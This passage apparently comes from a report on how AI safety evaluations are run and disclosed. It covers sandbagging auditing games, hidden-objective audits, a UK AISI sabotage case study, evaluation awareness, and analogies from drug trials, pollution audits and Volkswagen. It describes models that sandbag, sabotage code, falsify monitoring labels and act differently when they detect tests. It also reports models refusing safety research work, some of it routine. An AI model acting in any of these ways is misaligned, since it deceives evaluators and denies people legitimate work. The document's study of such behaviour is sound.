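Still, in both phases of the final sandbagging game, a pass should have made a reader more worried. The red team was trying to produce this result, so the game is a poor guide to an ordinary developer with an ordinary model. Taylor and colleagues consider it representative of a malicious developer that wants to fool evaluators. The games therefore suggest that audits may fail against the developers a regulator would most want to identify. The false alarm rate is probably higher than it would be for real products, though, because a careful developer wouldn't give its model quirks designed to look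 suspicious.

False alarms can also come from the test itself. Bronder (2026), in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, had a model play a text adventure and declare whether its quest was complete or unreachable. The game's software held the true answer. When Bronder added one sentence explaining what counted as success, false declarations fell from 18 of 59 games to none of 58. In a separate comparison, Bronder let the model answer "incomplete" as well, and firm declarations fell from 38 of 40 games to 7 of 40. The study covers one model in one game, so the size of these effects may not carry over. But if two developers tested their models with instructions that differed by a sentence, one model could look dishonest and the other honest even if the models were identical.

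### What more access adds

The three best tools in AuditBench were black-box tools, which test a model without access to its weights or other internals. In each, a second model wrote many varied prompts for the model under investigation and passed the responses to the agent. These tools raised the agent's success rate from 35.5% with chat alone to between 52% and 58%. They require control over the raw text that the model continues, which a customer using a chat window doesn't have. So an external evaluator would need more than a normal account even for this kind of black-box testing.

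Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity helped only with some models. They raised the agent's average success rate from 40% to 47% when Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour by training on documents that described it and had used the milder of two methods to discourage confessions. With the stronger method, the agent did 3 to 4 percentage points worse using these tools than using chat alone. One tool that pushed models towards honesty often made them confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent's overall success rate with it fell to 22%.

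In the earlier hidden-objective game, Anthropic found that tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were key to its agent's success. This conflicts less with the AuditBench results than it seems to, because Anthropic's model had learned its objective from documents, as had the AuditBench models on which internal tools worked best. Searching the training data is an obvious way to find such a fault, but usually only the developer can do it.

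In the sandbagging game, the blue team used its access to the weights to run probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes gave raised deception scores for one sandbagging model, but the team ignored this correct warning and cleared the model. Double negatives also raised the scores, and the team could not tell which signals to trust. External evaluators with the same access would face this problem unless they had already checked their probes on similar models.

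Permission to train the model helped more. The blue team trained a model on a single correct solution to a test question and then ran the test again. One example can't teach a model much, so a large jump in its score suggests that it already had the ability. The method exposed the sandbagger that the team had cleared in the first phase. The other sandbagger underperformed only on hacking challenges, and the team ran out of time to try the method on those. Later analysis showed that it would have raised the model's score by about 35 percentage points.

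Clean models sometimes improved as well. One gained 10 points on a science test, and the team continued to suspect it. Taylor and colleagues therefore think the method is better at removing underperformance than at detecting it. They recommend that developers use it before measuring dangerous capabilities, even if they don't suspect sandbagging. A developer that wants its model to look less dangerous has no reason to follow this advice, so a regulator would need an external evaluator with permission to train the model. Planted sandbagging may also be easier to remove than sandbagging that emerges on its own.

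### Testing real models for sabotage

Evaluators of commercial models have no list of known faults against which to check their results. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. The tasks included writing training data, summarising experiments and choosing software to monitor other models.

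The institute varied the purpose of the research, because a model might have more reason to resist some projects than others. Some projects aimed to reduce self-preservation in AI models, or to stop models from reporting people to the authorities without good cause. Others had ordinary goals such as improving mathematical ability. The scenarios also varied in whether the research would change the assistant itself or a different model, and whether the assistant worked alone or with a user.

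The institute found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. An automated judge flagged a small share of conversations, but human reviewers checked a subset of these and judged all of those to be false alarms. In most, the model had given reasonable grounds for a choice that was not the best.

Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the safety research, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 refused much less. The overall refusal rate did not depend on whether the research would change the assistant itself. Sonnet 4.5 also refused outside the tests, when the institute's own staff asked it to help format descriptions of the scenarios for the study. A refusal is at least visible to the user, but it can end a scenario before the model has a chance to sabotage anything. The result is therefore probably weaker evidence about the two models that refused most, although the testing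 software could go back and try a different approach.

How much this result should lower estimates of the risk depends on how often the test catches sabotage, which the institute couldn't measure without a model deliberately made to sabotage. The best available evidence is the experiment by Treutlein and colleagues, which used Anthropic's version of the same testing software, Petri. It suggests that tests like these can catch a model that sabotages openly. Neither study covers a model that sabotages only when it is confident it won't be caught, which the institute lists among its study's limitations.

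Results also depend on the choice of scenarios. In July 2026 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, which presents four case studies of models from several developers. The models' behaviour included sabotaging code and falsifying labels used to monitor AI. The institute's finding concerned particular models in particular scenarios, so these cases don't refute it, but they do mean that a developer can't cite a clean result in one set of scenarios as evidence about sabotage in general.

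### How often models recognise a test

To make its tests realistic, the institute recreated the working environment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and ran tasks there based on its own staff's use of the product. It showed models pairs of transcripts, one from this environment and one from real use, and asked which came from the test. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance.

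Models could still pick out the sabotage scenarios. They often cited the high stakes and sensitive subject matter, which a more realistic environment can't disguise. An overall recognition rate understates this problem, because these are the scenarios that could expose a saboteur. The institute replies that models would be equally suspicious of such tasks in real use, so the tests would still be representative if real use included them.

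Models also mention, without being asked, that they might be in a test. The early Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases when it answered without written reasoning and 17.1% with it. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never did so, but the institute could not see its reasoning.

Such mentions can become rarer while recognition improves. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite results from the UK institute that Anthropic published in a 2026 system card:

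| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned a test unprompted | 11.0% | 2.3% |

The second row shows the kind of figure that system cards typically report. Someone who saw only that row would conclude that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models on 746 transcripts of tests and real use. It measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, where guessing would give 50%. The results ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the closed models from each of the three companies, the newest scored highest.

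These scores measure an ability that researchers drew out with well-chosen questions, so they don't show how often a model thinks about testing on its own. The scores also depend on the method. Questions that worked well for one model could work badly for another, and using a fixed set lowered some scores by up to 8 points. Differences in which model had written the real-use transcripts accounted for 11% of the variation in ratings, enough to change the ranking of models. A table comparing developers on evaluation awareness could therefore mislead unless the same people tested every model and corrected for these effects.

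*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned testing so often. If developers trained models to stop mentioning it, evaluators would lose a sign that a model may recognize the test, and their tests would be no better.

Donnelly and colleagues checked whether researchers could instead use a model's internal activity to detect when it recognizes a test without saying so. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to print a symbol whenever it took a prompt for a test and not to mention testing in its reasoning. They then used the symbol to check three families of detection methods. None could reliably predict when the symbol would appear, even though the researchers regard this as an easy case.

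Recognition also varied widely between tests. The symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers to a general-knowledge exam, but in only 5% of responses to harmful requests from HarmBench, a common safety test. When an instruction stated that the model was being evaluated, the HarmBench figure rose to 94%. The model may rarely have recognized HarmBench as a test without that instruction, or it may sometimes have recognized it without the symbol appearing.

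### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In the studies that Donnelly and colleagues review, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) adjusted models' internal activity to strengthen or weaken their awareness of testing. This changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the effect differed between models. Schoen and colleagues (2025) added or removed thoughts about testing in models' written reasoning, which changed how often the models took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues (2026) made similar changes to the reasoning of open models and found at most small effects on their answers.

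The results may differ because the studies used different models and measured different things. It may also be that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour without appearing in its written reasoning, in which case deleting a sentence about it would change little. Consistent with this, Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) found that knowledge of how evaluations work, acquired in training, can make models behave more safely in tests even when they never mention being tested. The small effects that Knecht and colleagues found are therefore only modest reassurance.

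Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Li and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave because it can tell that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. A safe developer would then get a false alarm. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are abilities that vary independently. This is a reason not to convert a recognition score directly into a false pass rate, because a model that identifies 89% of tests might exploit none of them.

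An evaluator with access to a model's weights may be able to stop it from behaving differently in tests. Hua and colleagues trained a model to do this, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. They could check that the adjustment had worked because they knew what difference they had trained into the model. An evaluator wouldn't have that knowledge about an unfamiliar model, and so wouldn't know whether the adjustment had worked.

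### From planted faults to real ones

Planted faults may be easier to find than faults that arise in training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the narrow training used to plant a fault changes a small and readable part of a model, whereas a natural fault might be more diffuse. In the sandbagging game, the planted faults may instead have been harder to find than natural ones. The red team trained the models directly to underperform, so the models did not have to plan this in their reasoning, where auditors might have seen it.

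In AuditBench, the same 14 behaviours were easier to detect in models trained by some methods than by others. Averaged across tools, the agent found them in 51% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22% on the hardest. Nobody knows which group better resembles a real misaligned model, or whether either does. It would be a mistake to use the detection rate from one of these experiments to calculate the risk of a commercial product.

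The auditors also knew that they were taking part in an exercise. In AuditBench, the agent was told to identify a planted behaviour, so it had good reason to keep looking. An auditor who has checked ten real models and found nothing serious may give up sooner on the eleventh.

Evaluators learn more from missing a planted fault than from catching one. An automated summary that omits blatant sabotage would probably omit subtle sabotage too, so Anthropic's experiment is good evidence that a person should read the worst transcripts. Bowman's success doesn't show that he would catch a model that hid its sabotage, and Treutlein and colleagues don't claim that it does.

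Auditors sometimes find behaviour that nobody planted. Anthropic's conversational agent uncovered several oddities in the Claude 4 models, including what the company calls a "spiritual bliss" state. This is evidence that the method works outside auditing games, but it doesn't provide a detection rate, because nobody knows how many natural faults the agent missed.

A regulator could also use planted faults to judge the developer itself, by having an external evaluator plant one in a copy of the developer's model and checking whether the company's usual audit finds it. The result would measure the company's care more directly than a test of its finished model. Treutlein and colleagues ran much the same exercise, but Anthropic itself trained the saboteur models, supplied the auditor and decided to publish the result.

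## How buyers read results, and evidence from other markets

Even an accurate test helps little if buyers misread the results or don't notice that some are missing. The theory of selective publication assumed that buyers reason correctly about both. Experiments suggest that people often don't, although even incomplete information can help them choose better products.

### Choosing between AI systems of unknown quality

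Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, recruited 330 people online and gave each 30 decisions. Participants judged whether a picture showed skin cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. They could answer each question themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned 30 coins (about 10 US cents) for each correct answer. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Based on earlier research, Erlei and colleagues expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time.

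Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, depending on the group. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system and for a third of the bad ones. Each of the six resulting groups had 50 people. Another 30 people faced nine bad systems and also saw the quality of each system's training data, which identified the good system with certainty.

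The accuracy score is like a safety test that every safe developer passes, along with one third of unsafe developers. A high score lowers the probability that a system is bad from 30% to 12.5%, from 60% to 33%, or from 90% to 75%. The table's two columns of probabilities follow from the experiment's design, and the last column gives the measured effect of showing people the score.

| Bad systems out of ten | Chance that a random system is right | Chance that a high-scoring system is right | Extra coins per ten decisions |
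|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 36 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 24 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 8 (not statistically significant) |

A gain of 36 coins equals slightly more than one extra correct answer in ten. Erlei and colleagues conclude that people make worse use of partial information when bad systems are common. But the benefit would have shrunk even if everyone had reasoned perfectly. When nine of the ten systems are bad, even a high-scoring one is right only a third of the time, so people should ignore all ten and answer alone whether or not they see the score.

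With nine bad systems and no training data to guide them, participants still delegated 33% of their decisions, compared with 48% when six systems were bad and 60% when three were. The accuracy score had no significant effect on how often they delegated, but it helped them pick a better system when they did.

Participants' estimates of how many systems were bad also barely improved with experience, even though they found out after every decision whether the answer was right. They overestimated the number when bad systems were rare and underestimated it when bad systems were common. This kind of error distorts how people read any test. If a buyer thinks 30% of systems are bad when 60% are, they will take a high score to mean a 12.5% risk that the system is bad, rather than the true 33%.

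The people with full information made a different mistake by delegating only 57.7% of their decisions, although they could always choose a system that was right 90% of the time. This cost them 147 coins on average, equivalent to about five correct answers out of 30. They still got about three more answers in every ten right than people who had no information and faced nine bad systems. Erlei and colleagues suggest that participants may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also didn't test full information with fewer bad systems.

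If real buyers are this reluctant, a developer gains less from proving it is safe than the earlier calculations assumed. If 42% of buyers ignored a reputation for safety, the value of that reputation in the fee example would fall from 100 to 58. A safe developer would then expect to gain about 55 from an attempt, which is less than the fee of 60, so it wouldn't take the test either.

The bad systems in this experiment were only incompetent, which became obvious as soon as they gave wrong answers, whereas a misaligned model could give good answers for months. The accuracy scores were also correct, and no seller could choose whether to disclose them.

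### Whether people treat silence as bad news

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, gave sellers that choice in a laboratory game. One player, the sender, learns a secret number from 1 to 5 and can reveal it or stay silent, but can't lie. The other player, the receiver, then guesses the number. The sender earns more if the guess is high, and the receiver earns more if it is accurate. If everyone reasons as the unravelling argument predicts, senders reveal every number except perhaps 1, and receivers who hear nothing guess 1.

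In the experiment, senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Senders who expected receivers to guess high after silence withheld more, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. If senders hide only 1s and 2s, equally often, the best guess after silence is 1.5. If receivers guess 2, a sender with a 1 gains by staying silent and a sender with a 2 loses nothing.

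It doesn't take many trusting buyers to stop unravelling. In the earlier scoring example, with scores from 0 to 1, suppose that a share $n$ of buyers read nothing into silence and would pay a silent developer the overall average of 0.5. The other buyers correctly work out the average score of the silent group. If developers earn the average of what these buyers would pay, the score $x$ below which they stay silent satisfies

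$$x=n\cdot\frac12+(1-n)\cdot\frac{x}{2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{n}{1+n}$$

If one buyer in five is this trusting, the worst-scoring sixth of developers publish nothing. If half are, the worst-scoring third publish nothing, and the trusting buyers pay 0.5 for those developers' products, whose average quality is 0.17.

Feedback seems to teach people how to interpret missing results, but AI buyers get little of it. A company that buys a model without seeing a sabotage test result may never find out whether the developer had one. A regulator that deals with the same few developers every year has a better chance of learning what an unreported result means, especially if it can later inspect their records. Large customers may also be more sceptical than the participants in Jin and colleagues' laboratory experiment, which didn't test this.

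### A simulated market with private tests

Researchers can't change one testing rule in a real AI market while keeping everything else fixed, so Dave and colleagues simulated a market. Six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, the media, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers interact over 40 simulated months. In some runs, language models make decisions for the developers, the regulator and the funders, and in others everyone follows fixed rules. Each developer's product has six abilities, such as reasoning, coding and safety. Thirteen benchmarks weight these abilities differently, and so do the customers. The main measure is the gap between a product's benchmark score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs that benchmark matches best.

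Dave and colleagues compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions and weights are hidden from developers. When language models played the developers, private benchmarks narrowed the gap in 10 of 13 cases. They widened it in all ten runs for instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning.

The clinical benchmark mainly measures knowledge. The benchmarks as a whole reward reasoning more than knowledge, so the simulated developers had become better at reasoning. The private version of the clinical benchmark gave more credit for reasoning than the public version. Scores therefore rose even though the products were no more useful to customers who needed clinical knowledge.

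Secrecy itself contributed little to this. When Dave and colleagues kept results private but left the weights unchanged, each gap widened in 40% to 70% of runs, roughly what chance would produce. In the rule-based runs, more than 90% of the change came from scoring the same abilities with different weights, not from developers changing what they worked on. The simulation therefore mostly shows what happens when the hidden part of a test measures a different mix of abilities from the public part. It provides little evidence on whether secret questions discourage training to the test, the benefit that Truong and colleagues' theory predicted.

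Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not predictions. They chose the benchmarks' weights themselves, and nobody can observe real developers' true abilities well enough to check the simulated gaps. The result also depends on which customers' satisfaction is counted. If only the customers who care most about safety are included, the effect of privacy reverses for four of the 13 benchmarks, three of which get worse with privacy instead of better. The simulation also leaves out the internal tests that developers use to decide on a release. Evaluators could still use it as a reason to check that a test's secret questions measure what the test is publicly described as measuring.

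### Antidepressant trials and missing results

Medicine has better evidence on selective publication, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) holds trial results that doctors never see in journals. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008) compares the agency's files on 12 antidepressants with the published literature. The files covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients.

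| FDA's view of the result | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of trials were positive, but the FDA's analysis found that 51% were. Unpublished trials explain only about half of the gap. If journals had published the same 51 trials but described each result as the FDA did, 73% would have appeared positive. The other half comes from 11 trials that, in the researchers' opinion, journals presented more favourably than the results justified.

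Of the 23 unpublished antidepressant trials, 22 had negative or questionable results, so a reader who knew which trials were missing and assumed the worst about each would have been wrong only once. But doctors had no list of the trials that existed, and the published data did not reveal the problem. A common way to look for hidden results is to check whether small trials report larger benefits than big ones. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* plots the published data for each of the 12 drugs and finds no visible sign of this pattern in any of them.

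Doctors couldn't have corrected for the bias by discounting every drug's published results equally. The published literature exaggerated the drugs' effects by 32% overall, but by anywhere from 11% to 69% for individual drugs. The share of trials that went unpublished ranged from none for fluoxetine to 67% for bupropion. A uniform discount would have penalized the makers of the drugs with the most complete records. In a 2022 update, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues found that selective reporting was less common for newer antidepressants but had not disappeared.

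AI buyers are in much the same position as those doctors, and usually no regulator holds the complete file. A public register of tests would expose missing results but not favourable wording, so developers would also need to state before each test what result they would count as a failure. The 2008 study couldn't determine whether drug companies had failed to submit bad results or journals had rejected them. That ambiguity is smaller for AI because developers decide what goes into their own system cards.

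A complete set of results was also more useful in medicine than it would be for AI. Testing a drug doesn't change how it works, and these trials compared each drug with a placebo on a scale of depression severity, so the FDA could learn something reliable about a drug by reading every result. A regulator who read every result for an AI model could still misjudge its safety if the model behaves well whenever it detects a test.

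### Restaurant grades and what they improved

In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades of A, B or C, based on official inspections, for restaurants to display in their windows. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), by Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie, found that inspection scores rose and that restaurants' revenue began to depend more on their hygiene. It also estimated that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. Jin and Leslie argued that diners switching to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole drop, so restaurants must have improved their hygiene.

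Later data did not support the 20% estimate. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, collected more data on illness and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before the grades began. Illness was already unusually high by then and would have fallen anyway. Applying the original method to other southern counties that had not changed their grading showed the same "improvement".

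Even if this criticism is correct, inspection scores were still higher, but either cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors could explain that. In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho had already examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions. Almost every restaurant in San Diego had an A, so the grade was nearly useless for choosing between them. In New York, a good score was a weak predictor of how clean the restaurant would be at later inspections.

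A government that introduced safety grades for AI could easily credit them with a fall in incidents they didn't cause, as happened with illness in Los Angeles. It would probably act after a run of serious incidents, and incidents would then be likely to fall even if the grades did nothing. Researchers caught the error in Los Angeles by comparing it with neighbouring counties. There may be no comparable group of AI developers outside the new rule, because there are only a handful of leading developers and many of them sell worldwide.

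Restaurants are also easier to grade. Inspectors used the same checklist for every kitchen in the county, and they know what a dirty kitchen looks like. AI developers run different alignment tests, and experts still disagree about what some of the results mean. Diners also have a personal reason to avoid a restaurant with a C grade, whereas an unsafe AI model may mostly harm people other than its buyer.

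### Pollution audits and who pays the auditor

Dave and colleagues also ran a small version of their simulation in which the evaluator earns money from the developers it scores. Developers can pay for extra attempts and for early information about new benchmarks. In two pairs of runs with language models, this arrangement slightly widened the average gap between scores and customer satisfaction. One developer gained about 8 percentage points of market share while spending a smaller part of its budget on safety. Two pairs of runs are too few to establish anything. A large experiment in India gives much better evidence about paid auditors.

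Factories with high pollution potential in Gujarat had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an attempt to fix this system. The researchers worked with the state regulator and randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group carried on as before. In the other, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent staff repeated some of the measurements to check them, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports.

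Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% actually did. Even if every factory they reported was over the limit, so were 52 of every 93 they passed. A pass therefore lowered the probability of a violation from 59% to 56% at most. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit.

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report a violation as compliance, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. But the reform changed several things at once, so the effect can't all be credited to the source of the auditors' pay.

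When an AI developer chooses and pays its external evaluator and decides whether to rehire it, the evaluator has the same incentive to please the developer. Part of the remedy would be easier to apply to AI than to factories, because a regulator could keep an exact copy of a model and ask a second evaluator to repeat the test, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day. Random assignment would be harder, because few evaluators have the necessary skills and there are few developers for them to work for. Even an evaluator paid from a central fund might hope for a job or a contract from the company it was testing.

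Better incentives also can't make up for a poor test. Gujarat's auditors could measure particulates accurately, but many chose to report different figures. The blue team in the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game wanted to find the right answer, yet it recommended deploying a model that was hiding its abilities. Repeating an evaluator's test would show whether the evaluator reported the score honestly, but not whether the score reflects how the model behaves in use.

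### Volkswagen's diesel cars and tests on the road

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in diesel cars that detected official emissions tests. According to the agency's notice of violation, the software used cues such as the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The emission controls worked fully during a test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The software could recognise the test because the procedure was standardised, with the car on rollers following a published pattern of speeds.

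Engineers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy a year earlier without examining the software. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, paid them to drive three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. The BMW's result showed that a diesel car could pass on the road, which made it harder for Volkswagen to argue that road tests were unfair to all diesel cars.

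Volkswagen first blamed technical problems and recalled the cars, but regulators retested them and found only a limited improvement. The company admitted to the software after regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models until it explained the results. Customers had put no such pressure on it, since nitrogen oxides mainly harm other people and an owner could be happy with the car.

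For AI, the closest equivalent to a road test is for outsiders to check how a model behaves with real users and compare that with its behaviour in pre-release tests. This would need a similar control, a model known to behave the same way in both settings. Unlike the West Virginia engineers, who needed only a car, some instruments and a road, outsiders would also need access to records of real use, which developers hold and which often contain private conversations.

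The Volkswagen investigators also had a much easier fault to find. The cars broke the emissions limit during ordinary driving, so a few trips were enough. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 uses, an investigator has to check about 30,000 uses for a 95% chance of seeing one case, and then has to recognise it as misbehaviour. A model might also behave better if it notices signs of monitoring, whereas portable instruments didn't change how the Volkswagens ran. Finally, Volkswagen's employees wrote the software deliberately, so investigators could trace it to people who knew what it did. That may be impossible for behaviour that a model learned in training.

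## What AI developers publish and leave out

Nobody holds a complete record of AI developers' tests like the FDA files that let researchers count the antidepressant trials journals never published. Researchers therefore mostly check developers' published documents against a list of what they should contain, which reveals gaps but rarely their causes.

A developer's published evaluations can have gaps for four reasons. The developer may not have run a test, or may have run it and withheld the result. It may have published the result without describing the method well enough for anyone to interpret it. Or it may have published the result for one configuration, such as the model with every safeguard switched on, and left out a worse result for another. Forcing developers to publish every result would not close all of these gaps, because readers also need to know the methods.

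### A falling transparency score

The Foundation Model Transparency Index lists 100 pieces of information and gives a company one point for each one it discloses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on their main models. Seven companies wrote reports on their own practices, and the researchers searched public documents for the other six, with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each item separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then correct or add to the record, and their changes raised the average score by almost 10 points.

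The final average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024, but the two editions used different questions. Of the 100 questions in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were altered and only 9 were unchanged. Some of the altered questions were deliberately harder. For example, a company no longer earns a point for a vague description of what its model can do, and has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. The set of companies also changed. Seven of the nine companies in both editions scored lower in 2025. Wan and colleagues give the size of the change for eight of the nine, and the average is a fall of about 6 points, roughly a third of the overall drop.

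There is more direct evidence that some companies have become more secretive. In 2024, OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power, but in 2025 it did not. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but none for Llama 4. Fewer companies also cooperated with the researchers. Of the 19 companies approached for the 2024 edition, 14 wrote reports, compared with 7 of 23 in 2025.

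Many of the 100 items, such as water use and organisation charts, have little to do with whether a model is safe. The items on testing are more relevant here:

| What the company disclosed | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests, at release | 12 |
| The risks it considered | 9 |
| The safeguards it added after the main training | 8 |
| Thresholds for unacceptable risk | 7 |
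| Outside parties it hired to evaluate risk | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| How well its safeguards worked | 3 |
| Code and prompts to repeat its capability tests | 2 |
| Code and prompts to repeat its risk tests | 1 |
| How many test questions were in the training data | 0 |

Companies publish capability results because these help sell the product. Risk results can put customers off or end up as evidence in a lawsuit. The table doesn't show whether a company that reported no risk results at release ran no risk tests, withheld the results, or published them after release. Google, for instance, is not among the four companies that reported risk results at release, but it published chemical and biological risk results for Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025.

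*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) covers many more models but different concerns, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the treatment of data workers. It scores 186 reports that developers published at release and 183 later sources, 152 of them entirely from outsiders. The developers' coverage of these concerns was sparse and often superficial, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact declined over time. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously.

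Part of this contrast comes from how Reuel and colleagues collected their sources. They gathered developers' release reports whether or not they mentioned these topics, but found outside studies by searching for the topics. This problem doesn't affect their other main finding, that outsiders can test a model for bias once it is on sale, but only the developer can say where the training data came from or what the model cost. Developers said in interviews that such disclosures often get low priority unless they help with sales or legal compliance.

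Neither survey has much information about AI agents, which can browse the web or run code on a user's behalf. The 2025 AI Agent Index found that only 4 of 30 agents had their own system cards. A card for the underlying model may not cover the risks of giving that model tools.

### Results without their methods

STREAM is a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its items include how many questions a test had, how human experts performed on it and which safeguards were active. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who helped write STREAM, applied it in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports were among the most detailed available at the time.

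Of the 23 items, 16 were each met in full or in part by at least one report, but the reporting of any single test usually met far fewer. One of the o3 tests met 11 of the 20 items that applied to it, and another met 8 of 22. No Opus 4 test met more than 11, and no Gemini test met more than 5. None of the reports met the other seven. They gave no sample questions, no full account of how testers tried to get the best performance out of the model, and no statement of which results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

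Without an account of how hard the testers tried, a low score is only weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

OpenAI's o3 report shows how the choice of test version can hide a change between models. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, so a reader would have concluded that nothing had changed. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the newer model did have more of this worrying ability. OpenAI may not have intended to hide the difference, since SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report came out.

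Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores with those of earlier Gemini models, and the new model was somewhat better, but the report left out the scores of human experts. When Reed and colleagues added them, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and roughly level on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of one test, so that comparison favors the model. A regulator would probably care more about a model reaching expert level than about how far it had improved on the previous one.

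These findings cover only three reports, and developers now publish much longer ones. Reed and colleagues already had the impression in 2025 that reporting was becoming more detailed. But even a 200-page card can omit a condition that would change how a reader interprets a score.

### Results with and without safeguards

Whether safeguards were on is often the most important of these conditions. Suppose two released models each help with 2% of dangerous requests. With their safeguards switched off, one helps with 4% and the other with 80%. If both developers publish only the 2% figure, the models look equally safe. But the second model would be far more dangerous if someone found a reliable jailbreak or stole the weights.

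Publishing only the figure measured without safeguards would also be misleading, because readers wouldn't see that a developer had reduced the risk from 80% to 2%. The gap between the two figures would be one of the few published numbers that measure a developer's care. Having both figures also helps show, when a model scores badly on a biology test, whether it can't answer the questions or refuses to.

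STREAM asks developers to state which safeguards were active during a test and how they adapted the test to those safeguards. In Wan and colleagues' survey, only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI reported how well their safeguards worked. This information has probably become more important since then, because developers now sell the same model as separate products with different safeguards. Anthropic does this with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and a test result for one can be wrong for the other.

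Outsiders can't always fill this gap by testing the product themselves. The Norwegian research institute Simula compared Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with earlier cards and competitors' cards. According to its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic added a background safeguard that lowers performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling the user. An outside tester who got a low score would not know whether the model lacked the ability or the safeguard had suppressed it.

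One objection to publishing figures measured without safeguards is that attackers would learn which model is most worth attacking. A developer could instead publish a range, or state only whether the unprotected model crossed a threshold. Either would be enough to distinguish the 4% model from the 80% one.

### Chatbot Arena and the best of many versions

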